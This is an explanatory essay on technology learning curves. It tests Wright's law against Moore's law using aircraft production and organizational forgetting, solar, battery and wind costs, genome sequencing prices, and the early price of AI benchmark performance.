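Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here E is experience at the start of a month, q is the number of planes built in a month, and δ is the fraction of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, E is cumulative production. Benkard's estimate is 0.96, so Lockheed lost 4% of its experience each month. At that rate, 39% is gone after a year and half after 17 months. Economists call this organizational forgetting, though it can happen without any individual worker forgetting anything.

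Lockheed's workers held most of its production experience. When orders fell, the company laid workers off and often could not rehire them. Its union contract also gave senior workers first claim on many jobs, so filling one vacancy could move people between as many as ten positions, and many of them needed retraining.

A new version of the plane explains part of the rise in hours. Only about 70% of Lockheed's experience carried over between the versions, and the first plane of the new type took about 25% more labor than one of the old type would have. Benkard also tested whether a strike in 1977, the rate of production or input prices could explain the rise, but none explained it as well as forgetting. A time trend added almost nothing once the model included forgetting. The data on this plane therefore don't support Moore's law, perhaps because Lockheed avoided changing its production process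 once work was under way.

Benkard's estimates imply the following effects of a complete halt, using an exponent of 0.63 for the experience that remains:

| Length of halt | Experience left | Labor per plane on restarting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 78% | 17% higher |
| 1 year | 61% | 36% higher |
| 2 years | 38% | 85% higher |

These figures assume that experience fades at the same rate throughout a halt. Lockheed slowed production but never halted it for two years, so the last row is the least certain.

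Forgetting also changes the effect of a lasting slowdown. If a factory builds the same number of planes every month, its experience eventually levels off at 25 months' worth of output, because it then forgets as much as it learns, and its costs stop falling. A factory that permanently halved its output would end up with half as much experience and need about 55% more labor per plane. Under Wright's law, lower output would only delay further savings.

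### How common forgetting is

Forgetting may be much slower in other industries. Linda Argote and colleagues had reported rapid forgetting in wartime shipyards, but Thompson (2007) used better records in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found far lower rates, possibly zero. The results for ships and airliners need not conflict, since Lockheed's workforce was unusually unstable.

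Forgetting is also hard to detect when production is steady, as it usually is under military contracts. Benkard points out that the same data could fit either a 20% learning rate without forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. In their appendix, Lafond and colleagues found that the wartime labor data fit best if producers lost about 9% of their experience each month, though the fit was only slightly better than with no loss. Allowing for this loss raised time's share of the decline from 33% to 46%, because forgetting had masked some of the progress that came with time.

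Benkard notes that the industries where researchers had reported forgetting (aircraft, shipbuilding and service franchises) all depend heavily on labor and have high turnover. In chemicals and semiconductors, learning comes mainly from engineers who adjust the production process. A company can preserve much of that knowledge in its equipment and written procedures, so it should lose less during a halt.

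### Costs during a stop

The mixed law can include forgetting if retained experience E takes the place of cumulative production Z. Suppose that production stops and experience fades at a logarithmic rate d, which equals −ln δ. The logarithm of cost then changes each month by:

αd − m

When production stops, the cost rises if αd is greater than m. Without forgetting, d is zero, so the cost keeps falling at the rate m. For the L-1011, αd is about 0.026 and m is close to zero, so the labor needed for the next plane would rise by about 2.6% for each month without production. In the wartime labor data, with a loss of 9% a month, αd is about 0.02 and m is about 0.03, so the labor needed would still fall, but by only about 1% a month.

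If a technology follows Moore's law alone, its costs fall with time regardless of production, so a halt in production would not affect them. If its costs depend on production experience, Wright's law may understate the effect of a halt, because the producer can lose earlier cost reductions as well as miss new ones. How much it loses depends on whether it keeps its skilled workers.

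## Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries became cheap while their output grew quickly and fairly steadily. By Sahal's identity, a graph of their cost against cumulative production cannot show whether production caused the savings. There were also no wartime orders, placed regardless of price, to help separate cause from effect. Researchers instead work out which changes in design, materials and manufacturing made each part cheaper, and which of those changes depended on sales.

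### Prices and learning rates

A solar module is the panel itself, without the wiring, mounting and labor needed to install it. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, estimate that a module cost $29.07 per watt of capacity to make in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. For 2023, Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical figure of $260 per kilowatt, or 26 cents per watt, and find that the cost has fallen by about 12% a year since 1990.

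The usual learning rate for modules is about 20%, which Kavlak and colleagues cite for the period since the 1970s. Newer figures imply a higher rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer take 30% a year as the historical growth rate of solar deployment. If cumulative production grows at that rate while the cost falls by 12% a year, the Wright exponent is about 0.49 and the learning rate about 29%. That result is sensitive to the growth rate and the years chosen, so it doesn't prove that the learning rate has risen.

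A battery pack consists of many cells in a common casing and is usually priced per kilowatt-hour of energy it can store. McKerracher, an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, reports that the average price fell from $1,474 in 2010 to $108 in 2025, a drop of 93%, or about 16% a year. The average rose in 2026, which was only the second yearly increase since BloombergNEF began its survey in 2010, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026).

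Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, tracked the price of single cells from 1992 to 2016. It fell by 13% a year, and by 20% with each doubling of the cumulative market (the learning rate). Cells also became smaller for the energy they held, which matters a great deal in a phone or a car. When the paper counted energy density as part of what the buyer gets, the learning rate rose to 27%, so the estimate depends on how one defines the product.

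### What made solar modules cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues calculated the cost of a module by adding up three costs: silicon, other materials such as glass and metal paste, and costs that depend on the size of the factory, such as labor, electricity and equipment. They divided the sum by the module's power output and by the yield, the fraction of production that is good enough to sell. They applied this formula to 1980, 2001 and 2012.

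Because everything changed at once, it is hard to say how much each change saved. Module efficiency, the share of sunlight's energy that a module turns into electricity, rose from 8% to 13% in the first period and to 15.2% in the second. The first rise was proportionally about three times as large as the second, but it saved 17 times as much money per watt because modules were much more expensive then. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm of each change by a representative cost for the period, which makes the contributions add up to the total fall in cost.

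| Change | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 | Main source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% | Research |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% | Chip industry, later scale |
| Thinner wafers and less waste | 15% | 8% | 14% | Research |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% | Research |
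| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% | Scale |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% | Learning by doing |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% | Unassigned |
| Total fall per watt | $24.99 | $3.00 | $27.99 | |

The last column shows how Kavlak and colleagues sorted the changes. They counted a change as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line. Learning by doing covers only small improvements that came from repeating routine work. Over the whole period, research accounts for 59% of the fall, economies of scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%.

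The breakdown changes when each period is analyzed separately. Research accounts for about 61% of the fall in cost before 2001 and a little over 40% afterward, while scale's share rises from 19% to about the same as research's. A typical factory could make 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. In the formula, making a factory ten times as large cuts size-dependent costs per module by 46%.

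The figures for the whole period mostly describe the years before 2001, because they are shares of the fall in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall occurred by then. Wright's law concerns proportional changes, and the later fall from $4.08 to $1.08 was proportionally large. Weighting each period by its percentage decline (on a logarithmic scale) raises the share due to larger factories from 11% to about 19%.

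Routine practice on the factory floor, which the term "learning curve" suggests, therefore explains little of the solar learning curve. Sales could still have mattered a great deal, because companies build larger factories and pay for more research when they expect to sell more. Kavlak and colleagues assume that companies did half of the research, roughly in line with their share of spending. Adding this half to the effects of scale and learning by doing, they attribute about 60% of the decline to market growth and the government policies that stimulated it. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the share would still be about a third.

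The 60% figure is rough because it is based on who paid for research, not on who made each advance. It also attributes all savings from scale to the market. Some of the remaining decline came from outside the solar industry. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers mostly used silicon wafers that chipmakers had rejected, and they adopted chipmakers' methods for growing and slicing silicon crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that such outside developments contributed at most 23% of the decline. Solar companies would have benefited from much of this even if they had sold fewer panels, so it belongs in the time trend.

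Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the method overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The objection is fair, because a cost formula can show how much money higher efficiency saved, but not whether efficiency would have risen anyway in a smaller industry.

### Batteries before electric cars

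*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applied the same method to cylindrical battery cells, comparing those of the late 1990s with those of the early 2010s. About 38% of the cost decline came from getting more charge into each cell, 18% from cheaper material for the cathode (the positive electrode), and 14% from lower costs other than materials.

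The cathode shows how the first two combine. In the late 1990s, a gram of cathode material cost 8.7 cents and could hold 0.139 ampere-hours of charge. By the early 2010s, it cost 4.0 cents and could hold 0.180. The lower price alone would have cut the material's cost per ampere-hour by 54%, and the higher capacity brought the cut to about 65%. Manufacturers also wasted less material on the anode, the negative electrode, by reducing its excess capacity over the cathode from 40% to 7%.

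Research, mostly in chemistry and materials science, accounts for most of the decline in lithium-ion battery costs, and economies of scale account for less. Ziegler told MIT News that research was still the largest contributor during a roughly 20-year period starting five years after the batteries were introduced. So a product's cost can follow Wright's law quite well through many doublings of cumulative production, even when most of the savings come from laboratory research.

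For most of that time, manufacturers sold lithium-ion cells, which reached the market in 1991, mainly for camcorders, laptops and phones. A phone needs very little energy storage, so its maker could accept a price per kilowatt-hour that would have made an electric car far too expensive. The cells in the study are of a standard size that was common in laptops, and Tesla put thousands of cells of that size into each of its first cars. Carmakers could therefore draw on nearly two decades of experience that manufacturers had gained making cells for electronics.

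This affects how an analyst should count cumulative production. A count that started with the first modern electric cars would double many times within a few years, while the total for all lithium-ion cells grew much more slowly. An analyst who used that count would spread the same fall in price over too many doublings and underestimate the learning rate.

### Did demand cause the savings?

None of these cost formulas tests what would have happened with fewer buyers. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) estimates this with a model of competition between solar panel makers. The model covers 2010 to 2015, when panel prices fell by 75%, and includes 15 firms that made about 70% of conventional panels.

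Gerarden first estimated how strongly buyers in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world responded to prices and subsidies. He then inferred each firm's production cost from its market share, assuming that firms with lower costs sell more. He measured innovation by panel efficiency, because a more efficient panel needs less material per watt. Anyone can also verify efficiency, whereas a fall in a Chinese firm's apparent costs might reflect a government subsidy. On average, firms improved their panels' efficiency a little less than once a year. More frequent improvements would have increased their sales, so the rate they chose indicates how much each improvement cost them.

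Using these estimates, he simulated the industry without subsidies for buyers. If firms had still improved their panels as much as they actually did, buyers would have installed 51% less capacity. But a firm with fewer customers gains less from cutting its costs, so firms would also have innovated less and charged more. With this effect included, buyers would have installed 78% less capacity.

This is stronger evidence than a learning curve because the model allows for reverse causation, but the result still depends on the model's assumptions. One assumption is that high efficiency does not tend to coincide with anything else that lowers a firm's costs. Higher efficiency explains only 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs. The rest had other causes, such as cheaper silicon, and the study does not show how much those causes depended on demand.

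The savings in Gerarden's model also come from investment, which firms make because they expect to sell more. These savings don't depend on practice, so if the model is right, firms would invest less after a lasting loss of customers even if they kept all their accumulated experience.

Gerarden estimates that German subsidies spurred innovation that increased solar adoption, and that 86% of the increase occurred outside Germany. Bradt's *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry* finds that rooftop solar installers learn much more from their rivals' installations than from their own. A single country or firm that held back would therefore lose little of the cost decline, as long as the others carried on.

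### Solar farms and wind farms

Modules are only part of the cost of solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer collected about 20,000 data points on solar and wind power and separated the cost of the main piece of equipment from the cost of everything else needed to build a farm. Their data cover 65 countries for solar and 68 for onshore wind. Engineers call the second category balance of system, and it includes other equipment, installation and permits.

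| Component | Yearly fall in cost |
| --- | --- |
| Solar modules | 12% |
| Other costs of solar farms | 12% |
| Wind turbines | 4% |
| Other costs of wind farms | None |

The last row, which covers the other costs of wind farms over almost three decades, is evidence against the idea that growth makes everything cheaper. At 20% growth a year, which Baumgärtner and Farmer regard as consistent with the historical trend, cumulative deployment doubles about seven times in 28 years. Wright's law with a 20% learning rate would predict that these costs fell by nearly 80%. Moore's law does no better here, because it predicts that costs fall over time.

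Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are the reason. Manufacturers made wind power cheaper partly by building bigger turbines on taller towers, but these are harder to install. Crews may well have learned a lot without installation getting cheaper, because the job became more difficult. Solar panels stayed about the same size, so companies could standardize installation.

A component that does not get cheaper also changes the learning rate of the whole. Let s be the share of a wind farm's construction cost that goes to the turbines. If turbines get 4% cheaper each year and nothing else does, then:

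yearly fall in total cost = s × 4%

When turbines make up three-quarters of the cost, the total falls by 3% a year, the average that Baumgärtner and Farmer find. When turbines make up half the cost, as they roughly did by 2023, the total falls by only 2%. With growth at 20% a year, the turbines have a learning rate of about 14%, but the rate for the whole farm has dropped to about half that. An analyst who saw only the total might conclude that the industry was learning more slowly, even though turbine makers were learning as fast as before.

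This is why Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They forecast that in 2050 wind power will cost $43 and solar power $8 to $15, depending on which law holds. Solar power's growth has to slow before then, because at present rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. So far it has not slowed enough to show which law is right.

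Baumgärtner and Farmer also find that when a country's installation costs are above the world average, it tends to close about two-thirds of the gap within five to seven years. They think this is because countries learn from one another. Errors in the national figures could produce some of the same pattern, because an unusually high figure in one year is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one.

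### What the figure for China measures

Baumgärtner and Farmer also estimate that China accounts for only about 0.05% of the decline in solar costs, even though it makes most of the world's panels. The share is small because, in absolute terms, nearly all of the decline came before Chinese manufacturers entered the world market. Solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, before they entered, and has become about 10 times cheaper since.

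Suppose the price was $10,000 in 1957. It would have been $10 in 2005 and would be $1 today. Of the total fall of $9,999, only $9, or 0.09%, came after 2005. Baumgärtner and Farmer credit China with about half of the recent decline, because Chinese modules cost about a sixth as much as those in protected markets such as Japan. Half of the decline since 2005 is roughly 0.05% of the total fall. On this measure, nobody who joined the industry after 2005 could have contributed even 0.1% of the total.

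Proportional changes are more informative, since both laws describe percentage changes. A 10,000-fold decline is four tenfold declines, one of which came after 2005. If Chinese manufacturers made solar power five times cheaper, they contributed about 17% of the whole decline since 1957 and 70% of the decline since 2005. Even these figures are rough, because the price gap between China and Japan today does not show what panels would cost if Chinese companies had never made them.

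The small figure does support the conclusion that solar power had already become enormously cheaper while the industry was tiny. This fits Wright's law as well as Moore's, because growth from almost nothing can include many doublings.

### When demand outruns supply

Battery prices rose in 2026, which neither Wright's law nor Moore's law would have predicted. The largest increase was for stationary storage, meaning batteries for power grids and buildings. Joule Post reports that their price rose 23%, to $89 per kilowatt-hour, compared with 2% for electric car packs. Colthorpe (2026), in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*, reported BloombergNEF's forecast that stationary storage would grow very fast that year.

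Demand for storage in China had exceeded expectations, and manufacturers were short of the cheap type of cell that storage mostly uses. Lithium also cost more than twice as much at the start of 2026 as a year earlier, partly because of the demand for storage, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Packs in China cost $88. In North America, pack prices rose 16% to $145, partly because of the cost of local production and partly because of tariffs, which raise what buyers pay without making batteries harder to produce.

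The 2025 price had been unusually low for a similar reason. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes that year's decline partly to intense competition and excess cell manufacturing capacity. A learning rate estimated from those two years would mostly reflect a glut followed by a shortage.

Solar also had a shortage around 2006, when its demand for purified silicon overtook the chip industry's. The price of silicon surged until producers had built new plants. Rapid growth thus made both solar panels and batteries more expensive for a while. A slowdown in demand could lower prices for a year or two but reduce the investment that would cut costs later.

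Such swings are typically "not enough to impact the trajectory over a five- or ten-year time frame", according to Evelina Stoikou, who heads battery supply chain research at BloombergNEF and is quoted in Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027, though more gradually than in the past. A slower annual fall need not mean a lower learning rate, because a large industry takes longer to double its cumulative production.

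Some sources of savings run out. Solar manufacturers had raised their yield to 95% by 2012, so they could gain at most another 5 percentage points. Predicting when a whole technology will run out of savings is harder. Kavlak and colleagues calculated that the cost of a module would fall to 44% of its 2012 level if most of the variables in their formula improved by 25% and factories became ten times larger. They did not offer this as a forecast, and by 2023 the cost had fallen to about a quarter of its 2012 level.

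Their estimates also allow a rough calculation of how slower growth would have affected solar costs. If the solar market had grown half as fast but companies had kept up their research, only the savings from scale and routine learning would have been at risk. Those were about a third of the total, so the yearly cost decline would have been about 15% smaller. If private research had shrunk along with sales, about 60% of the savings would have been at risk, close to the wartime estimate of half, and the decline would have been about 30% smaller. The same slowdown in wind power would have delayed cheaper turbines, but the other costs of wind farms had no decline to slow.

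## Genome sequencing

The cost of reading DNA fell in sudden drops with flatter stretches between them, which makes it a harder test for both laws than the fairly steady declines of solar panels and batteries.

Sequencing means working out the order of the chemical units, called bases, in a DNA molecule, and a human genome has about three billion of them. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost at the centers it funds, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio describe the results in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. By their figures, sequencing a human-sized genome would have cost $95 million in September 2001, $7.1 million in October 2007 and $7,743 in October 2011. The cost then fell more slowly until a sharp drop in 2015, after which it hardly changed for three years. It was roughly $500 to $600 when the series ended in 2022.

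### What NHGRI counts as cost

The figures cover labor, chemicals, overhead, basic data processing and equipment, with the price of each machine spread over three years. NHGRI leaves out quality checks, project management, later analysis such as assembling the sequence, and the technology development that made sequencing cheaper. The figures include any profit the centers' suppliers earned, so they partly reflect prices. They are not adjusted for inflation, as Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes.

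For most of the period, the cost per genome is an estimate. The centers reported their cost per megabase (a million bases) for all their sequencing, including that of chimpanzees, honeybees and tumors. NHGRI multiplied this by the number of megabases that machines would have to read for a human genome. Each base has to be read several times, and NHGRI assumed six times for the older machines and 30 for most of the newer ones, which read shorter pieces. Real projects could cost more. The estimate for October 2005 was $13.8 million, but the dog genome, which is about as large as the human genome and was published that year, cost about $30 million.

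### From one fragment at a time to millions

Until 2007 the centers used a method named after the biochemist Frederick Sanger. A laboratory copied each DNA fragment many times in a separate reaction, using some altered bases that stopped the copying at random points. This produced copies of every length, each with a dye that identified its last base. A machine sorted the copies by length in a thin tube, and the order of the colors gave the order of the bases, 500 to 600 at a time. Because every fragment needed its own reaction, reading twice as many fragments required roughly twice as much of nearly every input.

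The newer machines hold millions of DNA fragments on a single surface. In the version that came to dominate, which Illumina acquired when it bought Solexa, the machine washes dyed bases over the surface. Each fragment takes up one base, a camera records the color at every spot, and the cycle repeats. Each round of chemicals and pictures therefore reads a base from millions of fragments at once.

These machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time, which makes it hard to assemble a genome from scratch. But scientists could match the short pieces to the human genome that the Human Genome Project had finished in 2003, at a cost of about $450 million for the sequence itself. Wetterstrand and LoTempio point out that the cheap later genomes depended on this expensive first one. Past output did lower later costs here, but the saving came from having one good genome to compare with, and reading more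 bases would not have produced the same saving again.

### Neither law fits

The table splits the series where the trend changed. Cumulative output is the total sequenced by the NHGRI-funded centers, and the percentages are calculated from the least rounded costs available.

| Period | Cost per megabase | Growth in cumulative output | Fall in cost per year | Fall in cost per doubling of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
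| Sept. 2001–Oct. 2007 | $5,292 to $397 | 35-fold | 35% | 40% |
| Oct. 2007–Apr. 2008 | $397 to $15 | 1.8-fold | Over 99% | 98% |
| Apr. 2008–Oct. 2011 | $15 to 9¢ | 489-fold | 77% | 44% |
| Oct. 2011–Apr. 2015 | 9¢ to 5¢ | 3.9-fold | 16% | 27% |
| Apr. 2015–July 2015 | 5¢ to 1.5¢ | 1.4-fold | 99% | 92% |
| July 2015–Nov. 2018 | 1.5¢ to 1.5¢ | 4.1-fold | None | None |
| Nov. 2018–May 2022 | 1.5¢ to 0.6¢ | 1.9-fold | 23% | 64% |

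Under Moore's law, the yearly percentage fall would be the same in every row. If the cost of sequencing a whole genome had fallen steadily from the first estimate to the last, by about 44% a year, it would have been about $270,000 in October 2011, which is 35 times the actual estimate.

Under Wright's law, cost would fall by the same percentage per doubling of cumulative output in every row. But the cost per megabase fell by 96% between October 2007 and April 2008, before cumulative output had doubled. That figure overstates the drop because the new machines read DNA in shorter pieces. The cost per genome, which accounts for this, fell by 81%. The change was also less sudden than the series suggests, because the new machines first appeared in 2005 and NHGRI did not include them until January 2008. Even so, accumulated practice with the old machines can't explain the drop, because the centers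 replaced them.

A defender of Wright's law could start a new count of output with each sequencing method. If all output after October 2007 came from the new machines, the cost per genome fell by about 40% with each doubling of their output between April 2008 and October 2011, which matches the learning rate for the Sanger machines. Both figures are uncertain, however. The count for the Sanger machines seems to leave out everything the centers sequenced before 2001, which would make their estimated learning rate too low.

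Reverse causation is a further problem. NHGRI's sequencing budget fell from a peak of $199 million in 2002 to $60 million by 2020, while yearly output grew enormously. The centers sequenced more mainly because sequencing had become cheaper. When a buyer spends a fixed budget, a 1% fall in price buys about 1% more, so the demand elasticity is 1. Under Nordhaus's model of reverse causation, the apparent Wright exponent would then be about 1 even if experience did nothing to lower costs. The measured exponent for the whole series, from 2001 to 2022, is 0.97.

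The flat stretch after July 2015 is harder to reconcile with Wright's law than the earlier plunge. Cumulative output doubled twice by November 2018, so a 20% learning rate would have cut the cost by 37%. Instead, the cost moved between 1.1 and 2 cents per megabase and ended where it began. A change in accounting probably doesn't explain this, since Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that the definition of production costs stayed the same through 2020. NHGRI's centers did only part of the world's sequencing, but using worldwide output would make the data fit Wright's law better only if that output had grown much more slowly than the centers' output.

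Unlike the drop in 2008, the one just before this stretch was mostly a saving from scale. It came with Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used largely the same chemistry as earlier machines but ran many instruments in parallel.

### Illumina's prices and its rivals

Illumina's production costs may have kept falling while the price its customers paid stayed flat. By the beginning of 2013, NHGRI had stopped collecting figures for the two competing types of new machine because Illumina's had taken over. A dominant supplier can keep part of a cost reduction as profit. If a company's production cost fell by 36% while its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose from 50% to 68%, its price would not change. Illumina's recent gross margin is 68%, according to AllMind's *Canaccord reiterates Hold on Illumina stock amid Roche competition*, an investor summary. The 50% is an assumption,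 and NHGRI's figures do not show whether the margin rose during the flat years. Still, a flat price is weaker evidence against Wright's law than a flat production cost would be.

Competition has since increased. Illumina (2025) put the price of a genome at around $200. In February 2026, Element Biosciences announced a machine that could sequence one for $100 (Human Progress, 2026). In October, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome. The Swiss company Roche also launched a machine that year, the Axelios 1, which first converts DNA into a longer molecule that is easier to read. According to Barchart, the Axelios 1 costs $750,000, Illumina's competing machines list for $985,000 to $1.25 million, and Illumina has about 70% of the market.

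So Illumina, the company with the most experience, does not advertise the lowest price. If each company learned only from its own output, newcomers should have found it very hard to undercut Illumina. But some of Illumina's experience probably reached them. Three former Illumina executives founded Element, and *A $100 Genome and a Courthouse Brawl* (2026), a blog post, describes lawsuits in which Illumina accuses Element of profiting from stolen intellectual property and Element accuses Illumina of abusing a near-monopoly. Low prices may also reflect thin margins, since newcomers need to offer a discount to hospitals and clinical laboratories, which are reluctant to change machines. J.P. Morgan analysts quoted in MedTech Dive call these customers "sticky".

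The newest prices cover less than NHGRI's figures did. The $60 covers only chemicals and other supplies. Ultima Genomics calculates it from list prices for an order of four wafers, the silicon disks that hold the DNA. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center, which owns one of the machines, charges outside customers at least $3,688 for a wafer with 10 to 12 billion readings. That is enough for 30 to 36 genomes, or roughly $100 to $125 each for sequencing alone. Human Longevity (2026) sells consumers a clinical-quality genome for $599. If the supplies for that test cost $60, making them free would lower its price by only a tenth.

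### Who paid for the new machines

Public money funded work on cheaper sequencing before there was a mass market. In February 2004 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which NHGRI is part, invited researchers to develop cheaper sequencing. The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* reported that a mammalian genome then cost $10 million to $50 million to sequence, and that the agency hoped to cut this by a factor of 10,000, to about $1,000, within ten years. That October NHGRI announced its first awards, including a group of grants that aimed to make sequencing a genome 100 times cheaper, with machines at or near commercial availability in about five years.

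The forecasts were fairly accurate. NHGRI's estimate of the cost of sequencing a genome fell below a hundredth of its October 2004 level by April 2009. The $1,000 genome arrived around 2015, about a year later than forecast.

One early grant gave 454 Life Sciences $5 million over three years for its "massively parallel" system, which read DNA on plates the size of a credit card. A year later the company announced that it had sequenced a bacterium, the first sequenced with the new approach, according to Bio-IT World's *NIH Announces Last Round of Advanced DNA Sequencing Grants* (2014). To do this within a year, the company must have had much of its method working already, so the grant probably sped up the project more than it started it. Private investors also funded 454, which was a subsidiary of the biotechnology company CuraGen. Bio-IT World considers the grant program a great success but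 does not give NHGRI sole credit for the fall in costs.

### Improvement before production

Other technologies have also improved a great deal in the laboratory. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies, including organic and carbon nanotube transistors, whose performance or cost improved quickly while nobody was producing them commercially. Without commercial output, there was no cumulative production in the usual sense, so the improvements could not have come from workers learning on a production line.

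Funk and Magee attribute the gains to deliberate research in which scientists created new materials, changed the processes for making them, and made device features smaller. Funk later wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* that new materials accounted for most of the rapid improvement, because they made better use of the physical effects each technology relied on. For instance, chemists can make an organic transistor switch faster by testing small samples to find a compound that charge moves through more easily.

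These cases show that a technology can improve rapidly without sales, but not how often that happens, since Funk and Magee selected technologies that had done so. A transistor that works well in the laboratory may also still be expensive to make by the million, and production experience could matter more at that stage. A defender of Wright's law could also count prototypes as production. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 takes almost seven doublings, though most of what researchers learn from the samples comes from varying the design rather than repeating it.

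Expected sales may still have motivated some of this research, as they do in Gerarden's model of the solar industry. Demand can lower costs in this way before production begins. Ultima had raised almost $600 million by the time it presented its first machine, according to the trade publication GEN. If its investors expected to earn $20 on each genome, they would need sales of 30 million genomes to recover $600 million, even without interest. If they expected a new law to halve those sales, they would need to earn $40 on each genome, and some projects would no longer look worthwhile.

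The early history of sequencing fits this account too. NHGRI sponsored the research and was also a likely customer for any much cheaper machine, since its centers had a combined budget of about $124 million in 2007. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute the fall in costs to large-scale sequencing combined with technology grants, but there is no good way to tell from the record how much each contributed.

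However, expected sales do not explain all of the research. NIH wanted cheap genomes for science and medicine, and it could have kept funding new methods even if commercial prospects had been poor. A restriction on sales would have hurt investor-funded companies more than grant-funded university laboratories.

When a new method arrives can matter far more than how much people have used the old one. If the new machines had come two years later and costs had meanwhile kept falling by 35% a year, a genome would have cost about $3 million in October 2009, 43 times NHGRI's actual estimate of $70,000. By contrast, if the centers had completed one fewer doubling of cumulative output with the Sanger machines, a 40% learning rate implies that the cost in October 2007 would have been about two-thirds higher. Cutting back on sequencing in those years would have done modest harm by itself, but cutting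 back on research at companies like 454 and Solexa could have postponed the largest savings.

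## How fast AI is getting cheaper and what counts as its production

The record of AI prices is short and comes from a boom in which use, spending and research all grew together. The price of a given level of performance has fallen faster than the price of solar panels, batteries or DNA sequencing, though researchers disagree about how much faster. What to count as AI's cumulative production is even less clear, because AI has no obvious unit of output like an airplane or a watt of solar capacity.

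### The price of a test score

AI companies usually charge software developers by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. They charge for the tokens a model reads and, at a higher rate, for those it writes. Many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too, so a model with a lower price per token can cost more per answer.

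The price at fixed capability avoids this problem. A researcher gives many models the same test, or benchmark, and records each model's score and the cost of taking the test, which is the number of tokens used times their price. The researcher then picks a score, finds the lowest cost at which any model had reached it by each date, and measures how fast that cost falls. Suppose one model uses 5,000 tokens per question at $10 per million tokens, and a later model gets the same score with 1,000 tokens per question at $2 per million. The price per question has fallen 25-fold, from 5 cents to 0.2 cents, although the price per token has fallen only 5-fold.

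*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, gives the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that price has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports declines of 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

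Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop. (Roodman and Bye call the older model o3, but the release date they give, January 31, 2025, fits a smaller model, o3-mini.) This example is extreme, since at 13-fold a year the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

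Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. The price of reaching a given score falls 66% per quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32% per quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology drive the price down. Wright's law would also fit this pattern if companies gained experience separately with each level of performance, because cumulative output doubles fastest when a product is new.

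According to Roodman and Bye, AI has become cheaper 4 times as fast as DNA sequencing, 6 times as fast as computing and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. These multiples appear to compare yearly declines in the natural logarithm of price. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, which is a logarithmic decline of 0.14 a year. A 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI is a decline of 2.56, about 18 times as large.

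The comparison is between a few early years of AI and averages over decades. The computing data end in 2001, and the AI data begin in 2023, with only rough estimates for earlier years. It may be fairer to compare AI with another technology's best years. From October 2007 to October 2011, NHGRI's estimate of the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 5.5-fold a year. AI's price has fallen about one and a half times as fast.

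Roodman and Bye consider their numbers reasonably representative but not exact, since benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The decline is also uneven. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

### Algorithms, chips and competition

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found a slower decline, with the price of a given benchmark score falling about 5- to 10-fold a year. It used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering. The estimate excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

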